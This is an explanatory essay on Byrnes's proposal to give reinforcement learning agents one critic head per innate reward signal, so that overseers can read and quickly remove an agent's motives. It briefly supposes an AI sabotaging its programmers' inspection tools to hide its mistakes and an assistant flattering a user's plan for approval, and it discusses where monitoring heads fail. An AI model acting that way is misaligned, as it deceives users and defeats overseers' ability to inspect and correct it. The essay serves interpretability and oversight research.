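# Separate Critics for Separate Innate Signals as a Way to Read an Agent's Motivations

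## Background: rewards, critics and built-in drives

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Most such programs also learn to estimate future reward. The part that makes this estimate is called the critic, and it usually outputs a single number. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposed a critic that makes a separate estimate for each built-in source of reward, so that programmers can see which source makes a given plan appealing to the agent. They would learn part of what motivates the agent without having to decode its whole network. Byrnes later came to think that the human brain does roughly the same thing, with innate signals such as pain, sweetness and social approval in place of a programmer's reward code.

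### Reward, value and policy

A child who touches a hot stove is unlikely to do it again, and this example illustrates most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The pain is a negative reward. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) define reward as a single number that the agent receives at each step, marking what is good or bad for it at that moment, and liken it to pleasure and pain. The child's way of acting in each situation, such as reaching for the stove or keeping back, is the policy, and the part of an agent that holds the policy is the actor. The child's understanding of how kitchens work, including that a glowing ring will hurt, is a world model. Value is the reward still to come, and the critic is the part of the agent that estimates it. A child who feels uneasy near the stove before anything hurts is responding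 to such an estimate.

Sutton and Barto make value exact in a later chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Write R₁ for the reward at the next step, R₂ for the one after, and so on. The return is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The value of a situation is the return that the agent can expect, on average, from there. Suppose a burn counts as −10, γ is 0.9, and the child is three steps away from it: crossing the kitchen, raising a hand, touching the metal. If the child is certain to go through with this, the value at the kitchen door is 0.9 × 0.9 × (−10), or −8.1. With the hand already raised it is −10. With γ at 0 the child would be what Sutton and Barto call myopic, and nothing would seem amiss until the last moment.

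Future rewards depend on what the agent will do, so a value is always defined for a particular policy. A lit stove has a very low value for a toddler who grabs at everything and a value near zero for an older sibling who keeps both hands back, though the stove is equally hot for both. A critic's estimate can therefore change even when the built-in signal stays the same.

Value can also differ from immediate reward in ways that are hard to guess. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square gives 10 points but sends the agent to a place where it will probably hit the edge, so the square's value is only 8.8. Leaving another gives only 5 points but sends the agent somewhere better, so that square's value is 5.3.

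The critic's values are estimates of future reward. Agents choose by these values, preferring situations with the best long-term prospects to those with the highest immediate reward, so the critic is a natural place to look for an agent's reasons. A world model lets the critic also assess actions the agent has never tried. For example, a child can imagine touching the stove in a grandparent's house and draw back from the idea. In Byrnes's account, the brain assigns values to thoughts, in a broad sense that includes plans, memories, imaginings and perceptions of the animal's surroundings.

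### Why one number hides the motive

Suppose a child is in a kitchen with a biscuit tin beside the stove and a parent who likes help with the cooking. If the idea of walking over to the stove now has a value of +5 for the child, that value could come entirely from the biscuit, entirely from praise, or from +9 for the biscuit and -4 for the risk of a burn. The total shows how strongly the idea attracts the child, but because it is a sum, nobody can recover the parts from it, however precisely they measure it.

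Byrnes gives the example of an advanced AI having a thought about its own thinking. The thought may be part of a plan to sabotage the tools that the programmers use to inspect the AI, or the AI may be tidying up its reasoning in a way they would endorse. The critic gives the thought a high value in both cases, since an agent of this kind pursues a thought at least partly because it has a higher value than the alternatives. An observer who sees that a pursued thought has a high value therefore learns little more than that the agent is pursuing it.

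A single value also doesn't distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. A chess program may receive reward only for winning, yet its critic will learn to assign a high value to positions in which it has captured the opponent's queen. In people, the chain from means to end can be so long that the person doesn't recognize the end. Byrnes imagines someone who has always watched football and has never noticed that their self-image as a fan developed entirely because it helped them fit in with friends.

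Byrnes gives two reasons designers have put up with this. An agent that compares plans has to rank them, which takes one number per plan. Learning a policy also takes one number, because it adjusts how likely a given thought or action is to come up again. But neither reason requires adding up the rewards before the critic learns from them. Byrnes expects the total to be a sum of components that differ in meaning from the start. A person would have one reward for eating when hungry, another for finding that a respected acquaintance likes them back, and dozens more. A machine might have one for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's.

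An observer could also study the world model instead of the critic, to see what a thought connects to and when it was active before. Byrnes doubts that this will be enough. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026), he describes the world model of a brain-like AI as a mountain of information, from the usual colour of tyres to a knack for some hard-to-describe type of maths problem. The entries are unlabelled because people did not write them, and some may be impossible to put into words, like the instincts of a charismatic salesperson. Understanding one entry may take careful study, and there are millions more, which keep changing as the system learns. A company that kept pausing its AI to check would fall behind a more careless competitor. Byrnes supports research on such methods but argues against relying on them alone. These problems make it attractive to have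 some part of the agent whose contents have meanings people know in advance.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. It learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones and become useful only through experience within the animal's lifetime. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits are specified by the genome, work from birth, and issue the innate signals. It also processes some sensory input itself. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an incoming bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run.

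A system that learns from scratch still has innate learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning, so it isn't a blank slate. Only the content is missing, as in an artificial neural network whose connections start at random values. The Steering Subsystem can also change during an animal's life. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights, which Byrnes compares to a counter in a fixed program.

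Adam Marblestone, in the magazine *Asterisk*, uses the division between the brain's learning and steering parts to explain why humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts. The learning parts have largely the same structure in both, but the steering parts supply different goals. In an AI, the steering part would be ordinary code. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, describes a "reward function slot" that the programmers of a brain-like AI could fill with whatever they want.

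All of this is Byrnes's hypothesis, not a consensus in neuroscience. He is unsure how far it is from the mainstream, partly because few neuroscientists have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly would probably support it. He expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind contains innate specialised modules.

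The evidence Byrnes offers is uneven. Some developmental researchers think that the brainstem, not the cortex, controls newborns' movements, which fits his hypothesis. But experiments on newborns are hard to interpret (researchers have disputed for decades whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue), and Byrnes admits that he does not know which ones to trust. Some brain areas also seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, which supports the hypothesis because the brain can use a random mixture only by learning how. He is confident mainly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and it keeps leading him to satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain. That is a fair reason for him to keep assuming it, but a much weaker one for someone who has not checked the explanations.

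Some outside support comes from cell biology. Recent cell atlases of the whole mouse brain, discussed in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, although most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. Chen and Macosko propose that learning regions grow by repeating a few standard modules, while steering regions need specialised cells for each separate drive or reflex. They thank Byrnes for inspiring this interpretation, so it is not independent of his work. The pattern also doesn't settle the question, because innate knowledge could in principle lie in how cortical cells connect rather than in how many types there are. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

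A programmer can build an agent with separate critics whether or not the brain evolved them. The hypothesis that it did gives us a reason to think the design could work at the level of human intelligence, but that reason is only as strong as the hypothesis.

Byrnes also claims that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate drives. One of his arguments is that MuZero, a game-playing program, would produce random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would never start fighting for justice. This is convincing for programs like MuZero, but it is less clear that people learn entirely in the same way. If some human motives had no innate signal behind them, an observer who watched only the critics' predictions of innate signals would miss them.

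### The interface problem

Splitting a mind in this way makes it hard to explain how learned concepts trigger innate reactions. For example, an accountant's heart might start to race when they realise over dinner that a client's return breaks tax law. The circuits that speed up the heart are innate and do not represent tax law. The genome could not have connected the concept to these circuits in advance, because the concept forms in the cortex during the accountant's life, in neurons that nobody could have identified beforehand, and many people never acquire it.

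Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel shame, even though his steering circuits don't represent "scientist" or "admiration". He treats this as a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how abstract symbols connect to things in the world. Programmers face the same problem if they want an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. Their code can't refer to that concept early in training, when the AI may not have it yet, or later, when it is somewhere in the unlabelled world model.

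The brain therefore needs a way to translate thoughts into signals its fixed part can use. Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors does this, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them in a human brain, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one takes in whatever is active in the learned part of the brain and predicts one signal of the fixed part. The thought of eating sweets raises the prediction of a sweet taste. The thought of the faulty tax return might raise the prediction of a stress response. The fixed circuitry receives no information about tax, only a higher or lower prediction of a particular signal. Simple innate rules can respond to that by releasing a hormone, widening the pupils, or marking the thought as good or bad.

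If Byrnes is right, brains have these translators because the fixed circuitry could not otherwise use learned concepts. The arrangement is also convenient for an observer, because the translators' outputs form a short vocabulary known in advance. In an AI, each output is a critic head, labelled with the signal that the programmers trained it to predict. If the output of the "social approval" head rises as the agent considers a plan, the observer gets a hint about the agent's motive that the total would not show.

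A head's label is a useful hint about the agent's motivations only if the head still predicts the signal it is named after as the agent keeps learning and meets situations unlike any in its training. It also matters whether the agent's choices depend on the heads' predictions, because a policy can follow learned habits instead.

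## How a set of labelled critics is built and trained

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent adds up its reward components and trains its critic on the total. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes proposed that the critic instead receive each component separately and learn a separate value for each one. When the agent compares two plans, it adds up each plan's values and picks the plan with the higher total. The policy still learns from a single number.

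In principle, using a separate critic for each innate signal does not change what the agent does, because the value of a sum of rewards equals the sum of their values. It only gives the programmers more to inspect. In a deep neural network, it means adding some extra heads to the critic.

### Removing a motive quickly

Byrnes also wanted programmers to be able to remove a motive at once if they decided they had been wrong to reward it. To show why this is hard with an ordinary critic, he imagines an alien that deletes a person's innate desire for the respect of people they admire. The person would keep telling jokes at first, and would stop only after a few evenings of watching everyone laugh and feeling nothing. Habits that had served the desire less directly might take months to fade. Byrnes thinks such a delay would be unacceptable in a powerful AI whose programmers had just found a fault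 in its rewards, and he compares it to a car whose wheels respond slowly to the steering wheel. With separate heads, the programmers could leave the faulty component out of the total, and the agent would immediately start evaluating plans as if that reward had never existed.

A commenter on the post objected that an agent with a world model doesn't need this, because it can look ahead, find that the approval at the end of a plan no longer brings any reward, and drop the plan. Psychologists test whether mice plan this way by changing the reward at the end of a maze and watching whether the mouse switches plans straight away or only after reaching the end several more times. The objection holds for plans short enough for the agent to imagine all the way to the reward. On longer plans, the agent has to stop imagining somewhere and rely on the critic's estimate of the rest, which will be out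 of date.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, also argue that an agent that has learned about each component of its reward can adapt almost immediately to a change of goals, whereas an agent that has only received the total has no basis for adapting. They go further than Byrnes by having the agent also learn in advance how to behave under goals it doesn't yet have. Byrnes leaves policy learning unchanged, mainly because of the extra resources this would take.

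### A worked example

Critics commonly learn by temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which each estimate moves towards the reward that comes next plus the critic's own estimate a moment later. With several heads, the calculation runs once for each:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

In this formula, x is the current thought or situation and x′ is the next one. Vᵢ is head i's estimate, rᵢ is the reward from that head's component on this step, and γ is the discount rate. δᵢ is the head's prediction error, and the critic corrects Vᵢ(x) by a fraction of it. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this formula to train critics for simulated robots, with separate heads for components such as forward speed and a penalty for straining the joints.

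Suppose an agent has the idea of inviting a friend to dinner, then cooks, then sits down to eat with the friend. The meal brings a reward of 2 for food and 3 for approval, and the earlier steps bring none. Assume that γ is 0.9, both heads start at zero, and the critic corrects the whole error each time.

At the first dinner, the estimates don't change until the meal, when the food head has an error of 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 and the approval head has an error of 3. At the second dinner, cooking leads to a situation that already has a positive estimate, so the food head's error during cooking is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, and the approval head's is 2.7. At the third dinner, the same thing happens one step earlier, and the idea of inviting the friend gets a value of 1.62 for food and 2.43 for approval.

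| Estimates (food, approval) | Idea of inviting | Cooking | Sitting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After one dinner | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| After two dinners | 0, 0 | 1.8, 2.7 | 2, 3 |
| After three dinners | 1.62, 2.43 | 1.8, 2.7 | 2, 3 |

After that there are no more errors. The total for the idea is 4.05, the same value a single-number critic would have learned, but an observer can see that approval accounts for 60% of it. The policy learns from the sum of the errors, for example 5 at the first dinner, so it learns exactly what it would have learned from a single-number critic.

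Real critics correct only part of each error, because a single experience may be misleading. If this one corrected half of each error, then after three dinners the two heads would output only 0.20 and 0.30 for the idea of inviting.

In the same example, separate heads also make the agent easier to control. If the programmers decide that the agent should no longer seek approval, they can drop the approval head, and the idea's total falls from 4.05 to 1.62 at once. With a single-number critic, they can only stop giving the reward. The idea then keeps its value of 4.05 through the next two dinners and falls to 1.62 at the third, even with full corrections.

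### What the extra heads cost

Byrnes guessed that learning 20 values instead of one would take a few percent more computation, because nearly all the connections in a deep network lie below the outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form of a value head, which multiplies each number in the network's last layer by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. If that layer holds 4,096 numbers, 20 heads need about 82,000 weights in total, while the whole network may have 7 billion. A thousand heads would enlarge such a network by less than 0.1%.

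Byrnes made a rougher version of the same argument about brains. He thinks that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, store the values, and that the relevant part has about a hundredth of the volume of the neocortex. If so, keeping 20 values would take few resources compared with building a world model.

Measurements on robots support him. Munn and colleagues found that calculating a separate loss for each component took negligible time. Their method slowed training by up to 54%, but almost all of the delay came from a step that Byrnes's design doesn't have. In that step, when a change to the policy would improve one component but worsen another, the method alters the change to protect the more important one.

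Byrnes also thought that separate heads might learn more accurately, since dividing up the reward gives the network some information about how the reward works. The evidence for this is mixed. MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added separate values to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and found that it performed about as well as before. Munn and colleagues tried separate heads without their extra step. This version did 2.1% better than a standard algorithm on average over 13 benchmark tasks, but 12% worse on two sets of tasks with added objectives. It also calculated a separate policy loss for each component, so the critic may not have caused the drop. It seems that separate heads need not harm performance, but there is little reason yet to expect them to improve it.

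Byrnes expects separate policies to take several times the resources, because the agent would have to learn a different set of habits for each reward, with no obvious way to blend them. He also thinks they would add little safety. Designing the rewards also takes substantial effort, since each head needs its own signal to learn from.

### The scorecard

Byrnes's later model of the brain keeps the separate predictions but replaces the simple sum with a hardwired rule. One of his examples is a person who feels sick and thinks of phoning a bakery to order a cake for next week. The thought forms in the cortex, and each Thought Assessor makes its prediction. The prediction of eating rises a little, but the prediction of salivation hardly changes because the cake is a week away. One Thought Assessor predicts valence, the overall goodness of the thought, and its output is high because this kind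 of cake was delicious last time. Byrnes calls the set of predictions a scorecard.

The scorecard goes to the Steering Subsystem, which combines it with information of its own, in this case the nausea. While the body is nauseous, a rule there lowers the valence of any thought that predicts eating. If the final valence is positive, the thought persists and can start to control behaviour, so the person picks up the phone. If it is negative, the brain drops the thought and another takes its place. Byrnes expects the person to find the idea of cake slightly disgusting but thinks they may well order it anyway, because the predicted valence is high enough to outweigh the nausea.

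The training signals come later, when the person bites into the cake. Taste signals travel to the brainstem as well as the cortex, and innate circuits in the brainstem respond with salivation, hormones and positive valence. The Steering Subsystem then sends each Thought Assessor the value it should have predicted. If the cake is better than expected, the Thought Assessors adjust, and the thought of that cake will then produce higher predictions. The final valence also trains the part of the brain that proposes thoughts, so that it proposes appealing thoughts more often.

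Unlike a fixed sum, a rule of this kind can produce a different decision from the same scorecard an hour later, once the nausea has passed, without any of the predictors having learned anything. An observer therefore needs to know the rule and the state of the body as well as the scorecard.

### Deferring and overriding

Most of the time there is no cake in anyone's mouth, so a Thought Assessor has no real signal to learn from. Byrnes's account of what happens then is central to his model, and he explains it with digestive enzymes, which the body should start producing before food arrives. A learned predictor guesses what the enzyme signal will be a fraction of a second from now, say 0.3 seconds. The Steering Subsystem can treat this guess in two ways:

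- In "defer-to-predictor" mode, it has no evidence of its own, so it uses the guess as the actual signal. The body produces the predicted amount of enzymes, and the same number goes back to the predictor as its training target.
- In "override" mode, it does have evidence, and it sets the signal itself. If food has arrived and there are too few enzymes, it calls for more. If the body has been producing enzymes for a long time and no food has come, it stops production. The predictor then learns from this real value.

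Deferring allows the predictor to predict far ahead. The prediction at one moment becomes the target for the moment before, so predictions spread to earlier moments, as in the dinner example. Eventually the predictor outputs whatever the next override is likely to be, even if that is many minutes away. Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. For 30 seconds there is no innate evidence that anything good is happening, but the Steering Subsystem defers to the positive valence prediction, so the person keeps going until the sweater is on and the override comes.

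Byrnes illustrates the model with a story by David Burns, who wrote *Feeling Great*. Burns was afraid of heights at school, and a drama teacher told him to stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, and then the fear vanished and did not return. On Byrnes's reading, the fear predictors kept producing the same output because nothing around them changed, and the Steering Subsystem kept accepting it. After a long period in which nothing had happened, an innate circuit forced the body to calm down, and only then the predictors received an error to learn from. The story fits the model well, but it is one anecdote, and other explanations of why exposure works would fit it too.

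The mode is set separately for each signal, so the Steering Subsystem might override the prediction of goosebumps while deferring to the prediction of valence. Byrnes also doubts that the choice is all or nothing, and expects something closer to a weighted average of the prediction and the Steering Subsystem's own evidence. A head that goes a long time without an override learns only from its own predictions and can drift away from the signal it is named after, which makes its label less reliable.

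In Byrnes's scheme, a critic's target is either the real signal or the next estimate, so its value is a prediction of the next override only. A textbook TD critic's target is the reward plus the next estimate, so its value is a discounted sum of all future rewards. Suppose the agent in the dinner example also eats a snack worth 1 while cooking. For the idea of inviting the friend, a textbook food head would settle at 0.9 + 1.62, or 2.52. A food head in Byrnes's scheme, without discounting, would settle at 1 because the snack comes first. Two heads with the same label and experience could therefore give different readings.

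Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to predicting the next override. His evidence is that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He holds this view tentatively and doesn't think much depends on it.

In the dinner example, value moved back one step per dinner, which is too slow to explain long plans. If each step lasted 0.3 seconds, a person would need to go on about ten million holidays before they could look forward to one a month in advance. Byrnes's solution is that some concepts stay active for a long time. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active when a person boards the bus to the restaurant and is still active when they bite into the sandwich. What the predictor learns at the first bite becomes attached to that idea, so one lunch may be enough for the prediction to be there the next time the person gets on the bus.

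### Three kinds of head

Some labelled heads predict a bodily signal, such as salivation or the stress hormone cortisol. These predictions are not good or bad in themselves. Cortisol might rise at the thought of a mugging or of asking someone out on a date, and it counts for or against the plan only if a rule makes it count. In Byrnes's model, these heads also help cause the reaction they predict, as when a person's mouth waters at the thought of a salty cracker. He believes most of them matter only for the next few seconds, and that planning further ahead depends mainly on the valence prediction.

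Unlike a salivation predictor, a value head such as the food or approval head in the dinner example measures one drive's share of the total value. All value heads use the same units, and their outputs add up to the total. If the agent sends its invitation on Monday for a dinner on Friday, the food value head might already output 1.62 while a salivation predictor outputs zero. Someone who used the salivation predictor to measure how much the agent wanted food would wrongly conclude that food had nothing to do with the plan.

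For AI, Byrnes recommends a separate valence head for each drive, such as curiosity, altruism or following human norms. This is sensible on its own merits, but his account of the brain supports it less than he suggests when he says that the brain does "more-or-less exactly" what he proposed in 2021. In his model, the brain has many predictors of bodily signals but only one prediction of overall valence, and the bodily predictions are inputs to a rule rather than parts of a sum. The Reward Bases model in neuroscience, by contrast, gives the brain a separate value for each type of reward.

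Programmers can also add heads purely for monitoring. Byrnes mentions "pseudo" value functions, which predict something the programmers want to know about but that brings no reward. For example, a head could predict whether the agent is about to change its own code. OpenAI used heads like this in OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the developers often could not tell whether the program was planning to attack a tower or just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They added small networks that used the program's internal state to predict who would win, how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end, and whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building.

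In one match against a human team, two of the program's heroes attacked a tower, and their predictions of helping to destroy it went up. Opponents then chased them away, and the predictions fell back to zero. Half a minute later, computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower without the two heroes' help. So the predictions had followed what these heroes were going to do, not just what would happen to the tower.

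OpenAI trained these heads much as Byrnes thinks the brain trains its own. The program learned from 30-second pieces of games, and most pieces ended before the result was known. The head learned from the result if the piece included it; otherwise, the head's own prediction at the end of the piece was the target. OpenAI found that this gave fairly accurate predictions.

If a head is meant only for monitoring, the agent must not use its output, and its errors must not change the rest of the network. OpenAI Five's heads only partly met these conditions. Most learned without affecting the network beneath, but the win predictor passed back a small part of its error, "for historical reasons". The wealth predictor influenced play because its output went to a hand-written script that decided which hero would buy items for the whole team. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*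 (2019) applied similar predictors to versions of the program from different stages of training. The later versions' internal states contained more information about future plans, and the predictors could look further ahead.

In *SkyNet* (2026), by contrast, the extra heads are meant to change the agent. The system is based on MuZero and plays games with hidden information. One extra head predicts the winner and the other predicts the final ranking. Their errors train the shared network to retain useful information about the hidden parts of the game, and the agent can use the predicted chance of winning when it plans. OpenAI Five's head could also be labelled "chance of winning", but its designers did not intend it to affect how the agent processes the game or chooses its actions.

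### Earlier versions of the idea

Byrnes found no matching earlier work in what he called an "extremely cursory" search. Readers of *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* then pointed out several precedents, including OpenAI Five's heads.

The oldest system on their list was Horde, which Richard Sutton and colleagues described in 2011 for use in robots. It ran many small learners at once on the same stream of sensor data. Each learned a general value function, which is a value function that can use any signal in place of reward, such as a light sensor's reading. Horde showed that an agent can learn many long-term predictions in parallel with TD methods. Its learners could also make predictions about different policies, including policies the robot was not following, whereas Byrnes's heads all make predictions about the one policy the agent actually follows.

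Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, are closer to the proposal. The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation. The agent learns how much of each feature to expect in future, then multiplies these amounts by the weights and adds the results to get a value. If the weights change, the values change at once. One commenter said this was exactly the combination Byrnes wanted, many values with one policy, and that it dealt with his worry about slow changes of motive. But Barreto's purpose was to help agents move between tasks, and the features don't need names that a person would understand. Byrnes's contribution was mainly to suggest choosing the components for their meaning and using the separate values to read an agent's motives.

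### Separate critics in language models

Developers have recently begun to train language models in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model scores a language model's answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that score higher. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with rewards for being helpful, harmless and humorous. A separate reward model supplied each reward, and a critic with one head per reward estimated how much of it was still to come at every point in an answer.

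Their method then merges the results into one number for training the policy. Instead of simply adding them up, it shrinks the penalty when a word choice looks bad for harmlessness but good for the other preferences taken together. The bigger the gain elsewhere, the more the penalty shrinks. This is meant to let the model get worse on one preference for a while on the way to a better overall balance. As a result, the harmlessness head may correctly predict harm that has almost no effect on what the policy learns.

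He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also keep the rewards separate until late in the calculation. They estimate how much better or worse an answer was than expected for each reward, then combine the estimates using weights that reflect a user's preferences. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics processor, and they report that their method needs about the same computing resources as ordinary training with one reward. Both teams wanted better trade-offs between preferences rather than a way to read the model's motives, but their work shows that critics with separate values are practical at this scale.

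A critic with several heads and a reward model that scores several qualities are easy to confuse, because each may be a language model with a small extra layer on top and their labels may be identical. The reward model in *Pragma-VL* (2026), for example, has parallel heads for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. But a reward model judges the answer, while a critic predicts what the current policy will go on to earn. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes two practical consequences of this difference. The critic keeps learning as the policy trains, while the reward model typically stays fixed. The critic also gives an estimate at every token, or fragment of text, while the reward model gives its score at the end of the answer.

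Suppose a model is halfway through answering a question about mixing household chemicals. The output of the critic's harmlessness head could already be falling, because answers that begin this way have tended to end badly under the current policy. The reward model would score harmlessness only once the answer was complete, and the score would be the same whichever model had written the text. In Byrnes's terms, the reward model's scores take the place of the innate signals, and only the critic's heads correspond to the agent's own expectations.

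## What a label does and does not tell an observer

Suppose an agent is pursuing a plan that nobody can decode, and its approval head has a high output. An observer would like to conclude that the agent wants approval. That conclusion depends on a chain of five claims, in which i stands for an innate signal such as approval:

1. The programmers trained the head only on signal i.
2. So the head's output is a forecast of signal i.
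3. That forecast helped the thought survive.
4. So the agent pursues the thought for the sake of i.
5. So an observer who understands i knows something about what the agent wants.

The first three claims are factual. Programmers can confirm the first by reading their code. The second is about what the head has learned, and it fails if the head learned badly or if the situation is unlike any in its training. The third is about what caused the agent's decision. It can fail because a head with a large output may not have changed the decision, or because the policy acted from habit without using the critic.

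*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) supports the second claim by giving learned predictions an exact meaning. It treats the designer's choice of signal, policy and stopping point as a question and the learned estimate as an answer, which is accurate to the extent that it matches what really follows. For example, if a learner watching a game receives 1 for every move and nothing for the result, its value is an estimate of how many moves are left, however complicated the network that produces it.

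Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, point out that the signal, policy and discount rate show what a prediction is about, but not why it has the value it does. The weights explain an estimate that is a simple weighted sum of sensor readings, but not one produced by a deep network. An observer might learn that the agent expects approval from a plan without learning which part of the plan is supposed to earn it.

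In the fourth claim, "for the sake of" can mean two things. It may mean that the plan would lose its appeal if approval stopped counting, or that the agent has approval in mind as its goal and is looking for the best way to get it. The first three claims support only the first meaning. In Byrnes's account, people and brain-like AIs can want only things they have a concept of, such as football. Innate signals give value to these concepts, and the agent then wants football itself. The fifth claim is therefore right in a modest form. The observer knows which signal the want depends on, but still has to find out what the agent wants.

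### Tracing a motive to its source

Even the modest form can be very useful, because people often can't trace their own motives this far. Byrnes gives the example of a man who became a football fan only because it helped him fit in with his friends. The man would sincerely say that he loves the game. In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Byrnes compares the innate signal to a river that divides into smaller and smaller streams, each sustaining some habit.

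With labels, an observer could look at the thought "watch the match" and find nearly all its value in the approval head, rather than having to cut off the approval signal and wait months to see which habits faded.

When rewards arrive together, as in the dinner example, discounting shrinks them all by the same factor, so their shares of the total stay the same however many steps away they are.

Byrnes's more ambitious example is an AI that adopts a certain way of organising its own thinking because this has helped it brainstorm. Brainstorming has helped it prove theorems, proving theorems has helped it debug code, and ten more links lead to an innate drive. If each of the 13 links reduces the value by a tenth, a reward of 10 at the end gives the thinking strategy a value of about 2.5. All of that value appears in one head, which might be the one for curiosity or the one for doing what the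 programmers want. The observer can see which head it is without understanding the strategy or any of the links. This is the best argument for labelled critics, since the thoughts of a very capable AI may be the hardest to decode.

Other researchers already use separate values to explain much simpler agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes "reward bars" for an agent that might get a positive reward for damaging enemies and a negative one for damaging allies. Each possible action gets one bar per reward type, and a person compares the bars of two actions to see what the agent is trading off. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) argues, as Byrnes does, that a single value hides what counted for and against a choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that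 such displays may help laypeople understand how an agent's objectives affect its decisions, but holds that people need further explanation before they can act on the displays.

There is also some evidence that people benefit from seeing a machine's predictions. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski reviewed work on bionic limbs and similar devices, and found that users consistently distrusted systems whose predictions they couldn't see. In one task, a person controlled a robotic third arm while vibrations on their own arm conveyed the system's predictions of motor torque, a sign of coming impact. The person positioned the robotic arm more precisely with the vibrations than without them. But torque is much easier to understand than approval, and the task didn't involve inferring motivation from the predictions.

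### One source, many aims

Knowing which innate signal produced a motive can tell an observer little about what the motive aims at. In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes describes an innate "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when friends and idols seem pleased with them and bad when they seem displeased. He writes that we call the resulting motives "a desire to help" when they turn out well, but the same reward can also lead people to flatter, lie, pretend not to know about problems and compete for credit.

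When an AI assistant with an approval head reviews a user's business plan, it could point out a serious flaw, which would annoy the user at first and earn gratitude later, or it could praise the plan. If both options have an approval value of 4, an observer can't use the head to tell them apart, even though the head would be accurate in both cases and approval would be the true source of both motives.

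The same problem affects Byrnes's example of the AI that may be planning to sabotage its programmers' inspection tools. Labels would help if curiosity drew the AI to sabotage and obedience drew it to honest tidying, but not if it expected approval for both, for instance because broken tools would hide its mistakes. Byrnes hoped only to make the value function "less than totally useless" for understanding an AI.

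Wanting approval can lead to almost any behaviour, because what earns approval depends on what other people like. Byrnes notes that it can make people honest or ruthless, tidy or scruffy, keen on analytic philosophy or skateboarding. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. To predict what someone will do for approval, an observer has to know whom they admire and what those people value. That information is in the person's world model, which isn't labelled.

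Chance also affects which aim a source ends up supporting. Byrnes thinks the brain credits a reward to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. Someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit their hard work or their lucky underwear, and may afterwards feel drawn to whichever they credited. The same label would be correct in either case.

The fifth claim also requires the observer to know what triggers the signal. The signal's name is only a rough guide to this and can mislead. Byrnes's Approval Reward depends on what a person believes others feel, and even imagining their admiration triggers it. He suspects that many people give themselves small doses of it thousands of times a day. He also describes an eight-year-old boy who begs him to watch a video game victory. Byrnes watches and says that he still doesn't care, and the boy beams and thanks him. A head trained on that boy's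 signal would correctly predict a reward even though there was no approval.

### When a correct forecast reveals little

A head gives one number for everything that might follow, so very different prospects can produce the same output. If a pain head outputs −3, the agent may face a guaranteed pain of 3 or a one-in-ten chance of a pain of 30. An observer would probably want to intervene only in the second case.

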